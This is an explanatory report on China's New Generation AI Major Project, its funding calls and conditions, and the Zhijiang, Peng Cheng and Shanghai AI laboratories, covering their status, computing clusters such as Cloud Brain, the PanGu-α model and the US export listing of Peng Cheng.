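# China's New Generation AI Major Project and the Peng Cheng, Shanghai and Zhijiang AI laboratories

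## What are the Major Project and the three laboratories?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Major Project (the Major Project) is a research programme of the Chinese central government. The Ministry of Science and Technology opened it to applicants in 2018 as one of the Science and Technology Innovation 2030 projects, a family of long-running national programmes. The ministry publishes calls that list research tasks and the central funding for them, and research bodies and companies apply. In the same years, local governments founded three large AI laboratories: Zhijiang Laboratory in Hangzhou, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratories work in the same field as the Major Project and use much of the same vocabulary, but they have different founders.

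### The 2017 plan and the programme under it

The Major Project comes out of the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Four specialists in Chinese technology policy translated the plan into English for DigiChina (*Full Translation*, 2017). By 2020, Chinese AI was to be in step with the most advanced countries, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some of Chinese AI was to lead the world, and the core industry was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than one trillion yuan. The State Council acknowledged in the plan that China lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

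To close that gap, the State Council designed a programme it called "1 + N". The "1" is the Major Project, which is responsible for basic theory and for technologies that many applications share. The "N" is all the other AI-related work the state already funded: an older programme for chips and basic software, the sister projects on brain science and quantum information, the National Key R&D Programme, and the grants of the National Natural Science Foundation. The Major Project was by design the core of Chinese public AI research, but a laboratory with state money for AI may have got it from one of the other programmes.

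The plan made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for carrying the programme forward, with an implementation office inside the ministry and an advisory committee on AI strategy alongside it. A higher body, a leading group on reform of the science system, kept overall coordination. The research sites in DigiChina's text are largely existing ones, such as state key laboratories and national engineering laboratories, along with "a few internationally advanced innovation bases". The text also calls for local governments and businesses to help carry out the programme.

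The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), the call for 2018, states the Major Project's goal. The programme is meant to keep AI technology advancing and tie it closely to the economy and society, so that China first catches up with the leaders and then takes the lead. The ministry named five research directions, and the tasks in the call give an idea of what each one meant in practice.

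- **Big-data intelligence** is about getting from raw data to usable knowledge. One task asked for an engine that keeps adding to its own knowledge and answers questions in one or two specialist fields at least as well as the average professional.
- **Cross-media intelligence** means reasoning over text, images, sound and other media together. The ministry wanted a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, at a scale of a billion or more, and methods that infer causes where older systems only found associations.
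- **Swarm intelligence** (群体智能) sounds like drones, but much of it concerns people. One task dealt with how individual contributions in large open groups add up to a collective result, and with the incentives that steer them.
- **Hybrid human-machine intelligence** keeps a person in the loop. The ministry's stated reason was to avoid bad decisions and loss of control caused by the limits of AI.
- **Autonomous intelligence** covers unmanned vehicles at sea, on land, in the air and in space, as well as robots that learn precise assembly work.

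Four layers run across these directions: basic theory, supporting systems, key technologies and innovative applications. The 2018 call had seven tasks in basic theory, seven in key technologies and two in sensors and AI chips, which the ministry treated as part of the supporting system. It had no separate strand for applications. Theory teams had to produce something others could check, such as a test database or a test environment. Technology teams had to name a use and accept measurable performance targets. For chips, the ministry preferred teams already established in industry and required the most outside funding.

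None of the sixteen tasks was to train a large general-purpose language model. That is unsurprising for 2018, but it matters for judging how much the programme had to do with the models the laboratories built later. A draft for the first call of 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, keeps the same goal, directions and layers, and its first task is a neural network modelled on the structure of the brain.

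### Why a new-type research institution?

All three laboratories are what Chinese policy calls new-type research institutions (新型研发机构). The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) defines these nationally as independent legal entities that carry out research or technical innovation, or provide research services. They have several kinds of investor, operate on market principles and hire flexibly. An institution may register as a public institution, a non-profit social organisation or a company, so the category does not determine its legal form.

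Much of the appeal lies in the governance rules. A board, normally made up of funders, outside experts and the institution's own people, chooses the head and approves the budget and pay scheme. The head runs the research. The institution picks its own topics, sets up and closes research units as needed, recruits openly and pays market salaries. University staff can work there part-time under contract. The founder remains responsible for the institution and can dissolve it. The Communist Party also keeps an organisation inside it.

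The new institutions differ from university departments and institutes of the state academy. In a preface to the English text of the Ministry of Science and Technology's Opinions, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain that Chinese state-run laboratories have had trouble turning research into products, and that the new institutions let researchers profit from their inventions. This is surely part of the reason for the new form. Guangdong was already promoting it on similar grounds before the national Opinions appeared. The Guangdong Department of Science and Technology's provisional rules, *广东省科学技术厅关于新型研发机构管理的暂行办法*, are based on provincial policies of 2014 and 2015 and list transferring results to industry and incubating companies among the institutions' main functions.

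These three laboratories put basic research and national needs first, so the commercial explanation fits them less well than it fits a small applied institute. For them the attraction was probably the freedom to pool money and people. A province could bring in a university and a company as partners, offer salaries high enough to attract researchers from abroad, and still keep control. Zhijiang's deputy director, Yuan Jixin, made roughly this case in a newspaper report, *底气十足的之江实验室首场校招不设人数上限* (Wang, Wu and Ke, 2017). He said that neither mixed ownership nor public-institution status was unusual, but that the combination was a first for China. The laboratory needed public-institution status because it hoped to become a national laboratory, and a national undertaking needs the state's guarantee.

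The translators' preface also describes new-type institutions as not state-run, which is misleading here. Zhijiang is a public institution directly under a provincial government.

The label also does not indicate rank. The Zhejiang provincial government's 2020 policy paper on such institutions, *浙江省人民政府办公厅关于加快建设高水平新型研发机构的若干意见*, set a target of 300 in that province alone by 2022.

### The three laboratories

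| | Zhijiang | Peng Cheng | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2017 | 2018 | July 2020 |
| Founders | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Guangdong province and Shenzhen city | Launched by Shanghai's city government; partners unclear |
| Head | Wang Jian, appointed July 2023; 2026 position unconfirmed | Gao Wen, in post September 2026 | Zhou Bowen, in post July 2026 |
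| Size | 2,200 employees (2023) | About 410 scientists in strategic fields; total unclear | No firm figure |

Zhijiang Laboratory (之江实验室), which calls itself Zhejiang Lab in English, is the oldest of the three. The Zhejiang provincial government established it by a notice of 21 August 2017, *浙江省人民政府关于成立之江实验室的通知*, and it opened on 6 September in Hangzhou's Artificial Intelligence Town (China Daily, *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab*, 2017). The province, Zhejiang University and the technology group Alibaba all put in money. The university and Alibaba were to be its two "cores", with other universities and companies attached as outlying points, and a director was to run it under a council. It was to do basic and applied research on networks, AI, information security, sensing and smart manufacturing, and to support new industries. A year later it set up five centres, for robots, machine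 learning, chips, health data and internet search, according to China Daily (2018). The management initially wanted to hire 2,000 highly qualified people by 2022. The laboratory had 2,200 employees in July 2023, when the province appointed Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, to succeed Zhu Shiqiang as director. Yicai Global's report on the appointment named the province as sponsor and the university as co-organiser but did not mention Alibaba in that role, so the company's present stake is uncertain. It is also uncertain whether Wang is still director in late 2026.

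The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin research institute. The profile's figure of 410 scientists covers only fields that China designates as frontier and strategic, not the whole laboratory. The computer scientist Gao Wen was its director as of 13 September 2026 (Sun and Zheng, 2026, *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*). Peng Cheng is as much a network laboratory as an AI laboratory. *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会* (Zhu, 2026) lists its core directions as next-generation communication networks and networks that share computing power. Its computing cluster, Cloud Brain, has trained language models for companies. The laboratory also trains doctoral students, but a university grants their degrees. *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (Peng Cheng Laboratory, 2021)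 offered thirty places in a joint programme with the Southern University of Science and Technology. Students took their courses at the university and wrote their theses on major national research tasks that the laboratory had taken on.

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory on 11 July 2020, the last day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that companies also signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the ceremony, but does not name any founding partners of the laboratory. MERICS's *Profile* counts the laboratory among the new-type institutions and dates Zhou Bowen's leadership from July 2024. Zhou had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at the retailer JD.com. He was still the laboratory's director and chief scientist two years later,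 according to Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*. The laboratory's stated work includes foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks), AI for scientific discovery, technical standards and safety research. Zhou's account gives examples of what flexible hiring can mean in practice. He says that committees chosen by younger researchers help to set directions and allocate resources in each field, and that one doctoral student with a good proposal came to lead a team larger than those of some senior researchers.

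### In what sense are they national?

Much of the confusion comes from two Chinese terms that English writers tend to treat as the same. "National laboratory" (国家实验室) is a rank that an institution has to win. The Zhejiang provincial government wrote in 2017, for example, that Zhijiang should compete to become the national laboratory for network information. "National strategic science and technology force" (国家战略科技力量) is a looser description. Strengthening these forces is central policy, but people apply the phrase freely to institutions they regard as important to the country, and it does not establish an institution's ownership or rank.

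Zhijiang's status is the clearest. Zhijiang Laboratory's recruitment notice, *之江实验室2020校园招聘公告*, describes it as a mixed-ownership public institution directly under the provincial government, with 10 billion yuan in dedicated provincial funding. Zhejiang also gave it a part in founding the provincial laboratory system, which began with four laboratories in July 2020 (*Hangzhou to build four major labs*, 2020). The ambition of 2017 is well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that the laboratory achieved it.

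Peng Cheng's status is less clear. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes it as a provincial research laboratory that is "provincial government-owned", while the institute's separate profile introduces it as part of China's "national laboratory system". The laboratory's own 2021 admissions notice describes it as a base platform of the national strategic force in network information, and its partner China Telecom Tianyi Cloud makes a similar claim in *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室助推科技强国建设* (2025). None of these texts cites a central decision that gives Peng Cheng the rank of national laboratory. It may still hold that rank, but the texts establish only that it is a provincial and municipal institution that works on national tasks.

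The evidence on Shanghai AI Laboratory's formal status is even weaker. Fan and Jiang call it a national-level strategic science force, but this is the reporters' own description, given as they introduce a question about how it balances research and industry. Neither they nor MERICS give its legal registration or mention a central designation, so its formal status, beyond that of a new-type institution, is unknown.

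Song, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *我国省实验室的建设体系分析与相关建议研究*, counted more than a hundred provincial laboratories in China and defined them as platforms that provinces build to serve national strategic goals as well as their own needs. By that definition, a laboratory can belong to a province and still have a national mission. All three laboratories are best described as locally founded institutions with national missions, though that description may have to change for Peng Cheng and Shanghai if the central government publishes their rank.

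This does not by itself give them a share of the Major Project. Under the 2019 Opinions of the Ministry of Science and Technology, new-type institutions have the right to apply for national science projects if they meet the requirements of the call. In its founding notice, Zhejiang told Zhijiang to aim at the fields of the state's major science projects, but the notice did not mention the AI plan that the State Council had released a month earlier or promise a central grant.

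## How much Major Project money reaches the laboratories?

The Major Project's calls do not show how much money reached the laboratories, because the Ministry of Science and Technology did not list the eventual winners in them. But the calls limit the total to an amount that is low compared with what Zhejiang set aside for Zhijiang Laboratory alone. Their conditions favour applicants with a rich local sponsor, so the laboratories were well placed to win a share.

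### What the ministry offered

The Ministry of Science and Technology planned to spend 2.436 billion yuan of central money on the Major Project's calls of 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The amount fell with each call, from 870 million yuan in 2018 to 560 million in 2020, 534 million in 2021 (*科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*) and 472 million in 2022 (*科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*). The total would be higher if there were also calls in 2019, 2023 or 2024.

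| Call | Central money (yuan) | Tasks | Most projects possible | Matching funds required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million | 16 | 39 | 1:1 for shared technologies, 2:1 for sensors and chips |
| 2020 | 560 million | 22 | 60 | 2:1 for shared technologies and applications, 1:1 for chips |
| 2021 | 534 million | 21 | 50 | 2:1 outside basic theory, 4:1 for two farming tasks |
| 2022 | 472 million | 16 | 53 | 2:1, except for theory, most AI-for-science work and legal research |

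These are budget estimates from before the ministry chose any projects, so actual spending may have differed. The project counts add up the maximum number allowed for each task. If the ministry had funded that many, the average grant would have been about 22 million yuan in 2018 and 9 to 11 million in the later years. Actual grants were probably somewhat larger, because where the ministry allowed "one to two" projects, it normally meant to fund one. It would fund a second only if the top two applications scored about the same and took clearly different technical routes.

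### Who can meet the conditions?

An ordinary project lasted three to five years and could have up to five sub-projects and ten participating institutions. A laboratory could therefore lead a project, run one of its sub-projects or simply take part. Some theory projects were much smaller, with at most two institutions.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) described a two-stage review in the notice that came with the 2021 call. Applicants first submitted an outline of about 3,000 characters, which experts judged without an interview. The agency managing the review then shortlisted three to four times as many applications as it planned to fund. The shortlisted teams had 30 days to submit a full proposal, which their leaders defended by video. If a task attracted no more teams than there were places, the ministry stopped the process and reconsidered the task.

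That last rule applied only to tasks without a designated applicant (非定向申报). The wording implies that the ministry could also reserve a task for a chosen institution, so a Major Project grant does not prove that its holder won it in competition.

Every application also needed a recommendation from a central ministry, a provincial science department or an approved industry body. For a laboratory that belongs to a province, the obvious recommender is the provincial science department, which is part of the government that already funds the laboratory.

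The 2021 call required every participating institution, not just the leader, to have registered as a legal entity before 30 June 2020. Shanghai AI Laboratory launched eleven days after that date. Unless it had registered before its launch, it could not take part in that year's projects, and the 2022 call was its first chance. In that case, only the 472 million yuan from 2022, out of the 2.436 billion, would have been open to it in its own name.

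The matching rule probably shaped the field more. For example, a team that wins a central grant of 20 million yuan for a task with a 2:1 ratio must bring at least 40 million more from local government, companies or its own budget, so the central government pays at most a third of the total. At 4:1, the same grant requires 80 million more, and the central share drops to a fifth. A laboratory with a large standing budget from its province may be able to promise this money itself, whereas a university group would normally have to find a company or persuade its city to pay.

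This advantage has limits. Theory tasks required no matching money, so a good university group could compete for them on equal terms. Companies could also bring matching money, and the ministry required a company to lead some industrial tasks. In 2022 these included tasks on steelmaking, container ports and optical inspection, which a laboratory could join only as a partner.

It is also unclear how much of the matching money local governments pay directly. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *2022上海科技进步报告*, the city paid 124.6 million yuan in 2022 to match 929 projects under national research programmes, including grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, or about 134,000 yuan per project. The average covers many small grants and may hide some large payments, but it is far below the 40 million yuan in the example. Most of the matching money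 for large projects presumably came from companies or from the institutions' own budgets. The laboratories' budgets are partly local public money.

### The 2022 task on foundation models

By 2022 the Major Project's calls had moved closer to the laboratories' work on large models. The 2020 call included a theory task on understanding Chinese, which was to supply a general language model as one of its tools. In 2021 the ministry asked for a chip that could train neural networks across at least 128 connected machines. In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it issued a call that included task 3.3, devoted to foundation models.

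The research content was broad. It ran from new model architectures and training on several media at once to interpretability, compression and lower computing costs. The targets were more specific:

- Teams had to produce open-source training algorithms and a code library for multimodal models.
- Their software had to support efficient training across a thousand nodes on a cluster of Chinese-made chips.
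- It had to handle models with at least 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- The resulting multimodal model had to lead internationally on recognised benchmarks.

The ministry planned to fund up to eight projects, each with at most two sub-projects and four institutions. The projects ran for one year instead of the usual three to five, and the best could then get more money. Unusually for the programme, teams could choose part of the task and did not have to meet every target. But the code or technical method had to carry a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0 or version 2 of China's Mulan licence, so that others could reuse it.

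The ministry did not publish a separate budget for the foundation-model task. It reserved 40 million yuan of the year's money for young scientists, which left 432 million for the other fifteen tasks. An even split would have given the foundation-model task about 29 million yuan, or 3.6 million for each of eight teams. The real division was surely uneven, but unless the task got several times an even share, the grants could have paid for only a small part of the cost of training a competitive model with 100 billion parameters. The 2:1 rule applied here too, and teams needed access to a large cluster of Chinese chips. A laboratory with its own computing centre would have started with an advantage largely unrelated to the size of the grant.

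At the end of the year, each team had to submit its model for testing on a platform designated by the Major Project. The tests followed public standards, and the results counted toward both the final assessment and the decision on further funding. A separate 2022 task on game-playing and strategic AI, with up to five projects, also required tests on a designated platform.

The ministry did not name the operator. OpenI, an open-source AI community associated with Peng Cheng Laboratory, is a plausible candidate because it already had links to both shared code and shared computing, but there is no confirmation that it was the platform. If it was, Peng Cheng would have helped to test other teams' work for the programme, a role that would not appear in any count of its grants. Peng Cheng would also have had an obvious conflict of interest if it had applied for the money itself.

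### Can grant numbers identify the winners?

Without a list of awards, the natural place to look is the funding notes in research papers, which list sponsors and grant numbers. People often assume that the letters ZD in a Chinese grant number mark Major Project money. ZD probably stands for *zhongda* (重大), "major", which is part of the programme's Chinese name.

The letters ZD in a project number do not by themselves show that the money came from the Major Project. In October 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知* (2025) listed 21 AI projects funded by the city, with numbers such as 2025SHZDZX025G01. ZD stands for "major", a common word in the names of both central and local Chinese research programmes, so a search for ZD would count both kinds of money together.

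For Shanghai AI Laboratory, the best-known lead is the series of numbers beginning 2022ZD0160. The year matches the 2022 call, probably the first the laboratory could enter, and foundation models are one of its main fields. A link to task 3.3 is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require an official award list or the project's contract. Any ZD number in papers from Peng Cheng or Zhijiang needs the same check.

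Even a confirmed grant number would not show the size of the grant, and one paper can acknowledge several grants. Nor would it identify the lead institution, since up to ten institutions can share an ordinary project. A professor who works part-time at a laboratory may list it on a paper when the professor's university holds the grant. The number also would not show whether the award was competitive, since the ministry could reserve a task for one applicant.

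A count of funding notes could show that people at a laboratory worked on Major Project research, but converting that count into yuan would be guesswork.

### How does this compare with local money?

The Major Project's four calls together offered the whole country less than a quarter of the 10 billion yuan that Zhejiang set aside for Zhijiang Laboratory. The comparison is rough because the laboratory's recruitment notice did not specify how many years the province would take to pay. But even if Zhijiang had won a tenth of the money in the four calls, a remarkable share for one institution, it would have received about 244 million yuan, or 2.4% of the provincial sum.

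There is no equally firm figure for Peng Cheng or Shanghai AI Laboratory. Estimates on business-directory sites cannot replace an official budget, particularly since the laboratories may receive land, buildings and computing equipment from their cities on top of an annual budget. Local money may well dominate at these two laboratories too, given who founded them, but the evidence for Zhijiang does not prove it.

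In one well-documented case of local AI funding in Shanghai, the laboratory helped distribute the money. In April 2025 the city's science commission and Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly issued a call for basic research on large models. The commission's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025) lists nine technical directions, including robots that learn by themselves, reasoning in science, and tracing the sources of a model's output. Each direction could have two projects at a fixed 500,000 yuan. Up to three studies of how to manage such research could get at most 250,000 yuan each.

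The city awarded every available project. Its October notice lists 18 technical projects and three management studies, with total funding of 9.75 million yuan, the maximum allowed. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University won five projects each, and Shanghai AI Laboratory won none.

The laboratory still had considerable power over the projects. Applicants delivered their application papers to its offices and drew up budgets under its rules for basic-research funds. After the review, it negotiated with each successful team over what the team would deliver and how to test it. If they could not agree, the team lost the award. The best project in each direction could then qualify for a second round, worth one million yuan for technical work.

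The 9.75 million yuan is therefore not laboratory income and should not be included in an estimate of the laboratory's budget. A single Major Project grant could be larger than the whole round. The round is of interest because the laboratory acted much like a funding agency. Shanghai also had other channels. By the end of 2022 it had started fifteen municipal major science projects, including one on AI, but the commission's annual report does not give the AI project's budget or recipients.

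### The programme since 2025

The national programme reappeared under a different name in November 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced a call from the project office of a national major science and technology project on new-generation AI. Applications were open from 7 to 30 November. The first 2026 call followed in June, under the programme now called the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2026 Major Program).

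This is very probably the Major Project's successor. The programme office's stated goal, to make China a main world centre of AI innovation, repeats the 2030 aim in the State Council's 2017 plan. The office also kept, almost word for word, the old calls' appeal to local governments and the market to contribute resources. The sister project on brain science has gone through the same change. The National Natural Science Foundation of China issued that project's 2026 call under the heading of a National Science and Technology Major Program. But there is no official statement that the new AI programme replaced the old one and took over its projects or money.

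NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a notice to staff, directed applicants to a login page or the research office for the full guide. The general limits were familiar, with up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, and applications were due by 16 July. South China Agricultural University, however, posted the programme office's full guide, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), which describes a narrower and more centralised programme than the old one.

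All six tasks concern AI for scientific research. Together they allow up to 43 projects, each lasting two years:

- Up to 18 projects will build scientific agents, AI systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results, in nine fields such as chemistry, crop breeding and drug discovery.
- Ten will make data tools for ten disciplines, and up to ten more will collect data from large research facilities.
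- Two will work on storage and programming software for shared scientific computing.
- Three competing teams will develop tools to find and correct false scientific claims by AI models.

Some of the targets are hard to take literally. An agent project is supposed to attract at least 30,000 research users and produce at least five scientific breakthroughs in two years. If that applies to every team, this one task would have to produce at least ninety breakthroughs.

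The laboratories' position may have changed most on funding. Every task now requires matching funds of at least 4:1, a ratio that in 2021 applied only to two farming tasks, and theoretical work is no longer exempt. The programme office did not give a total budget, so it is impossible to tell whether the central government is spending more than before or spreading the same money more thinly. Either way, a body without a rich sponsor will find it harder to apply.

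Teams must also connect their results to shared platforms in the way a "responsible body" (主责单位) requires. The agents, for example, have to run on that body's own system for scientific discovery. In the brain-science programme, the responsible body is the National Natural Science Foundation. The AI guide does not name the one for AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a reasonable candidate because it works on AI for scientific discovery and has managed other teams' grants, but there is no direct evidence that it or either of the other laboratories has this role.

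## What have the laboratories built in computing and foundation models?

Peng Cheng Laboratory has mostly built computers, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has mostly built models. Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain showed that a large AI cluster could run on Chinese chips, and other cities have followed its design. Shanghai's Intern models are strong in specialised science but trail the best Chinese company models at long tasks that require planning and tools. Zhijiang Laboratory has worked on science models and on computing in orbit, but there is much less evidence of how well either performs.

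### Cloud Brain

The first Cloud Brain had a peak speed of 100 PFLOPS. One PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. Manufacturers of AI clusters usually quote it for low-precision arithmetic. Peng Cheng and Huawei planned Cloud Brain II to be ten times as fast, at 1,000 PFLOPS. It runs on the Atlas 900, Huawei's cluster of thousands of Ascend 910 AI chips. According to Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*, an Atlas 900 reaches 256 to 1,024 PFLOPS at half precision (16-bit numbers). Cloud Brain II's 1,000 PFLOPS was still a goal in September 2020, when the project moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district (Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020)).

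In July 2026 Peng Cheng and partners including Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University won a first prize in the national awards for scientific and technological progress for Cloud Brain II. Xiong (2026) reported in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* that the project had guided 25 computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan, and that companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile had built more than ten clusters of 10,000 Ascend cards each. Xiong's account of the design's spread is easier to believe than the claim that the project supported more than half of China's large models, because "support" could mean anything from training a model on Cloud Brain to using some of its software.

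The first 10,000 PFLOPS of Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III went into trial operation in October 2026 while construction continued, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). In November 2023 the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, had announced that the machine would use Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chip and reach up to 16,000 PFLOPS, as Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported. It is not certain that the machine uses the 910C.

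Cloud Brain III also took first place in June 2026 on the IO500, a world ranking of storage systems (Cailian Press's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首*, 2026). A cluster needs fast storage to read huge datasets and save copies of the model as it trains. The ranking does not measure computing speed.

The finished machine would equal about 1% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives as 1.59 million PFLOPS. Companies are building on a similar or larger scale, although Cailian Press describes the machine as the country's future largest single science facility of its kind. The computer maker Sugon had 60,000 AI chips running in Zhengzhou by April 2026 (China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, 2026). In July, Sugon exhibited a system with 100,000 cards (China Daily's *Supernodes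 emerging as new standard for computing power*, 2026). Chip counts alone do not show which cluster is the most powerful, because they do not translate directly into speed.

### China Computing Net

China Computing Net (中国算力网) is Peng Cheng's project to join many such clusters, which have different owners and use different chips, into one service. A user would describe a job and the network would find somewhere to run it, much as a grid supplies electricity without the customer choosing a power station.

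To do this, the network needs a live record of free machines. It then has to match each job to a suitable chip, bring the job and its data together, load software that works on that chip, and bill the user. The comparison with electricity is slightly too favorable, because software written for Nvidia chips usually needs changes before it runs on Huawei's, so a job can't always run on whichever machine is idle.

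Most of this is still to come, and by Gao's account the network is so far mainly an inventory of computing resources. At a forum in July 2026, he described three stages, according to a machine-translated wire story on Webull. The first, which he said was 70% complete, is to gather the country's computing resources into one database, which the National Data Administration uses to see the state of each centre in real time. In the second, which he expects to take about five years, closed groups of users will share capacity. The third is to open the network to the public, which may take ten or twenty years.

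Sharing computing power is attractive partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, mainly because the company could not get enough AI processors (中国证券报, 2026). A scheduler can get more work out of the chips already in the country by sending jobs to idle machines in another province, or by running everyday queries on weaker chips and keeping the best ones for training. Fang Lei, a computing supplier quoted in the same newspaper, argues that fast private networks already let a model developer buy capacity from two companies and use both sites together.

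Sharing computing power between cities cannot replace a large, tightly connected cluster. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them waiting. Links between cities have longer delays and usually less capacity than links inside a building. Even inside one building, ordinary stacks of servers struggle with the largest models, as Zhu and Zhao (2026) explain in *算力网系列白皮书之《超节点定义与实践白皮书》发布*, their report on a white paper that Peng Cheng helped to lead. The white paper promotes "supernodes", groups of chips wired so closely that they work almost like one machine.

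Sharing does not make the individual chips better either. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, accepts that a single Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's but argues that supernodes and clusters can compensate (Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*). A demanding test may come in 2027, when the model company DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 (DigiTimes' *News tagged Ascend*, 2026).

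### PanGu-α and later models

PanGu-α was an early test of whether Huawei chips could train a very large language model. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe three versions with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters. The largest had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion) and was the largest Chinese language model its developers knew of.

The team began with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. They removed duplicates, advertisements and web pages with too little Chinese. They also drew up a list of 724 sensitive words and discarded documents that contained more than three of them. About 65% of the remaining text came from web pages and 27% from e-books.

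The main engineering problem was memory. Storing the largest model took about 750 gigabytes, and training it took several times more, while an AI chip of the time held only 30 to 40 gigabytes. The team combined five methods of spreading the work or saving memory:

- **Data parallelism** gives several copies of the model different batches of text, then combines what they learn.
- **Operator-level parallelism** splits a single large calculation among several chips.
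- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each server a few of the model's layers, like stations on an assembly line.
- **Optimizer parallelism** divides up the extra data needed to update the parameters, so that each copy does not have to hold all of it.
- **Rematerialisation** discards some intermediate results and calculates them again when needed. It saves memory at the cost of extra work.

To train the largest model, the team divided its 64 layers into 16 stages, split the main calculations in each stage across eight chips and ran 16 copies of the model, using 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 Ascend 910 chips. They kept each eight-way split inside a single server, where connections were fastest, and used the slower links between racks for the less time-sensitive communication between copies. Slow connections also limit training across distant centres.

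At 256 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) per chip, the cluster had a theoretical peak of about 524 petaFLOPS. It was very probably part of Cloud Brain II, and if so, at least half of that machine's planned capacity was working by 2021. Actual training speed would have been lower than the peak, and the team released half the chips for other experiments halfway through the training steps.

PanGu-α showed that a Huawei cluster could train a model of this size, but there is less evidence on how well the finished model performs. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. It fell from 19.33 for the smallest version to 17.69 for the middle one and 15.59 for the largest. But the largest version had about ten times as much text to train on, so its size may not explain the whole gain. Its training loss was still falling when the team stopped,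 which they took as a sign that it needed more training. The team also ran few-shot tests, in which a model sees a handful of examples before it answers. They tested only the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the results do not show how useful the largest version was.

Peng Cheng later developed PengCheng Mind. *PCL*, an entry in the anonymous directory labindex, lists it among the laboratory's flagship models, along with PengCheng-Nebula for science and PAR for robots. The entry has no sources or test results, so it can't be used to compare these models with those of companies. The laboratory's work providing computing to other developers is better documented. MERICS reports that Cloud Brain helped Huawei and Baidu train language models and that developers now use it to run models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips.

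### The US case against Peng Cheng

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Peng Cheng on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it American goods or technology covered by US export rules. The department thought the laboratory's work was likely to support military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian institutions and the armed forces.

Peng Cheng has a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. MERICS describes it as one of China's most sophisticated and writes that the People's Liberation Army is believed to practise offensive operations there. Fang Binxing, who led the creation of China's internet censorship system, was behind the range. He has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable and harder to detect. MERICS also points to research on networks for aerospace and unmanned systems, and to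 smart-city technology that could be used for mass surveillance.

This makes a military connection plausible, but much of the evidence is circumstantial. Cyber ranges also train defenders, and Fang's opinions are not evidence of what soldiers did on this range. MERICS does not identify a particular military exercise or report a reply from the laboratory or Beijing.

The listing probably had little direct effect on Cloud Brain, because Peng Cheng had chosen Huawei chips years earlier. It could do more damage to foreign cooperation. MERICS counted 556 AI papers that researchers affiliated with the laboratory wrote with colleagues based in Europe between 2017 and 2022.

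### Zhijiang's science model and satellites

Zhijiang's GeoGPT is a language model for the earth sciences. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026), a presentation on digital government, lists it beside AlphaFold 3 as an example of a science model. The listing is little evidence of GeoGPT's quality, because Alibaba helped found the laboratory and the presentation's list has no test results. AlphaFold 3 is also a very different tool that predicts the structures of molecules.

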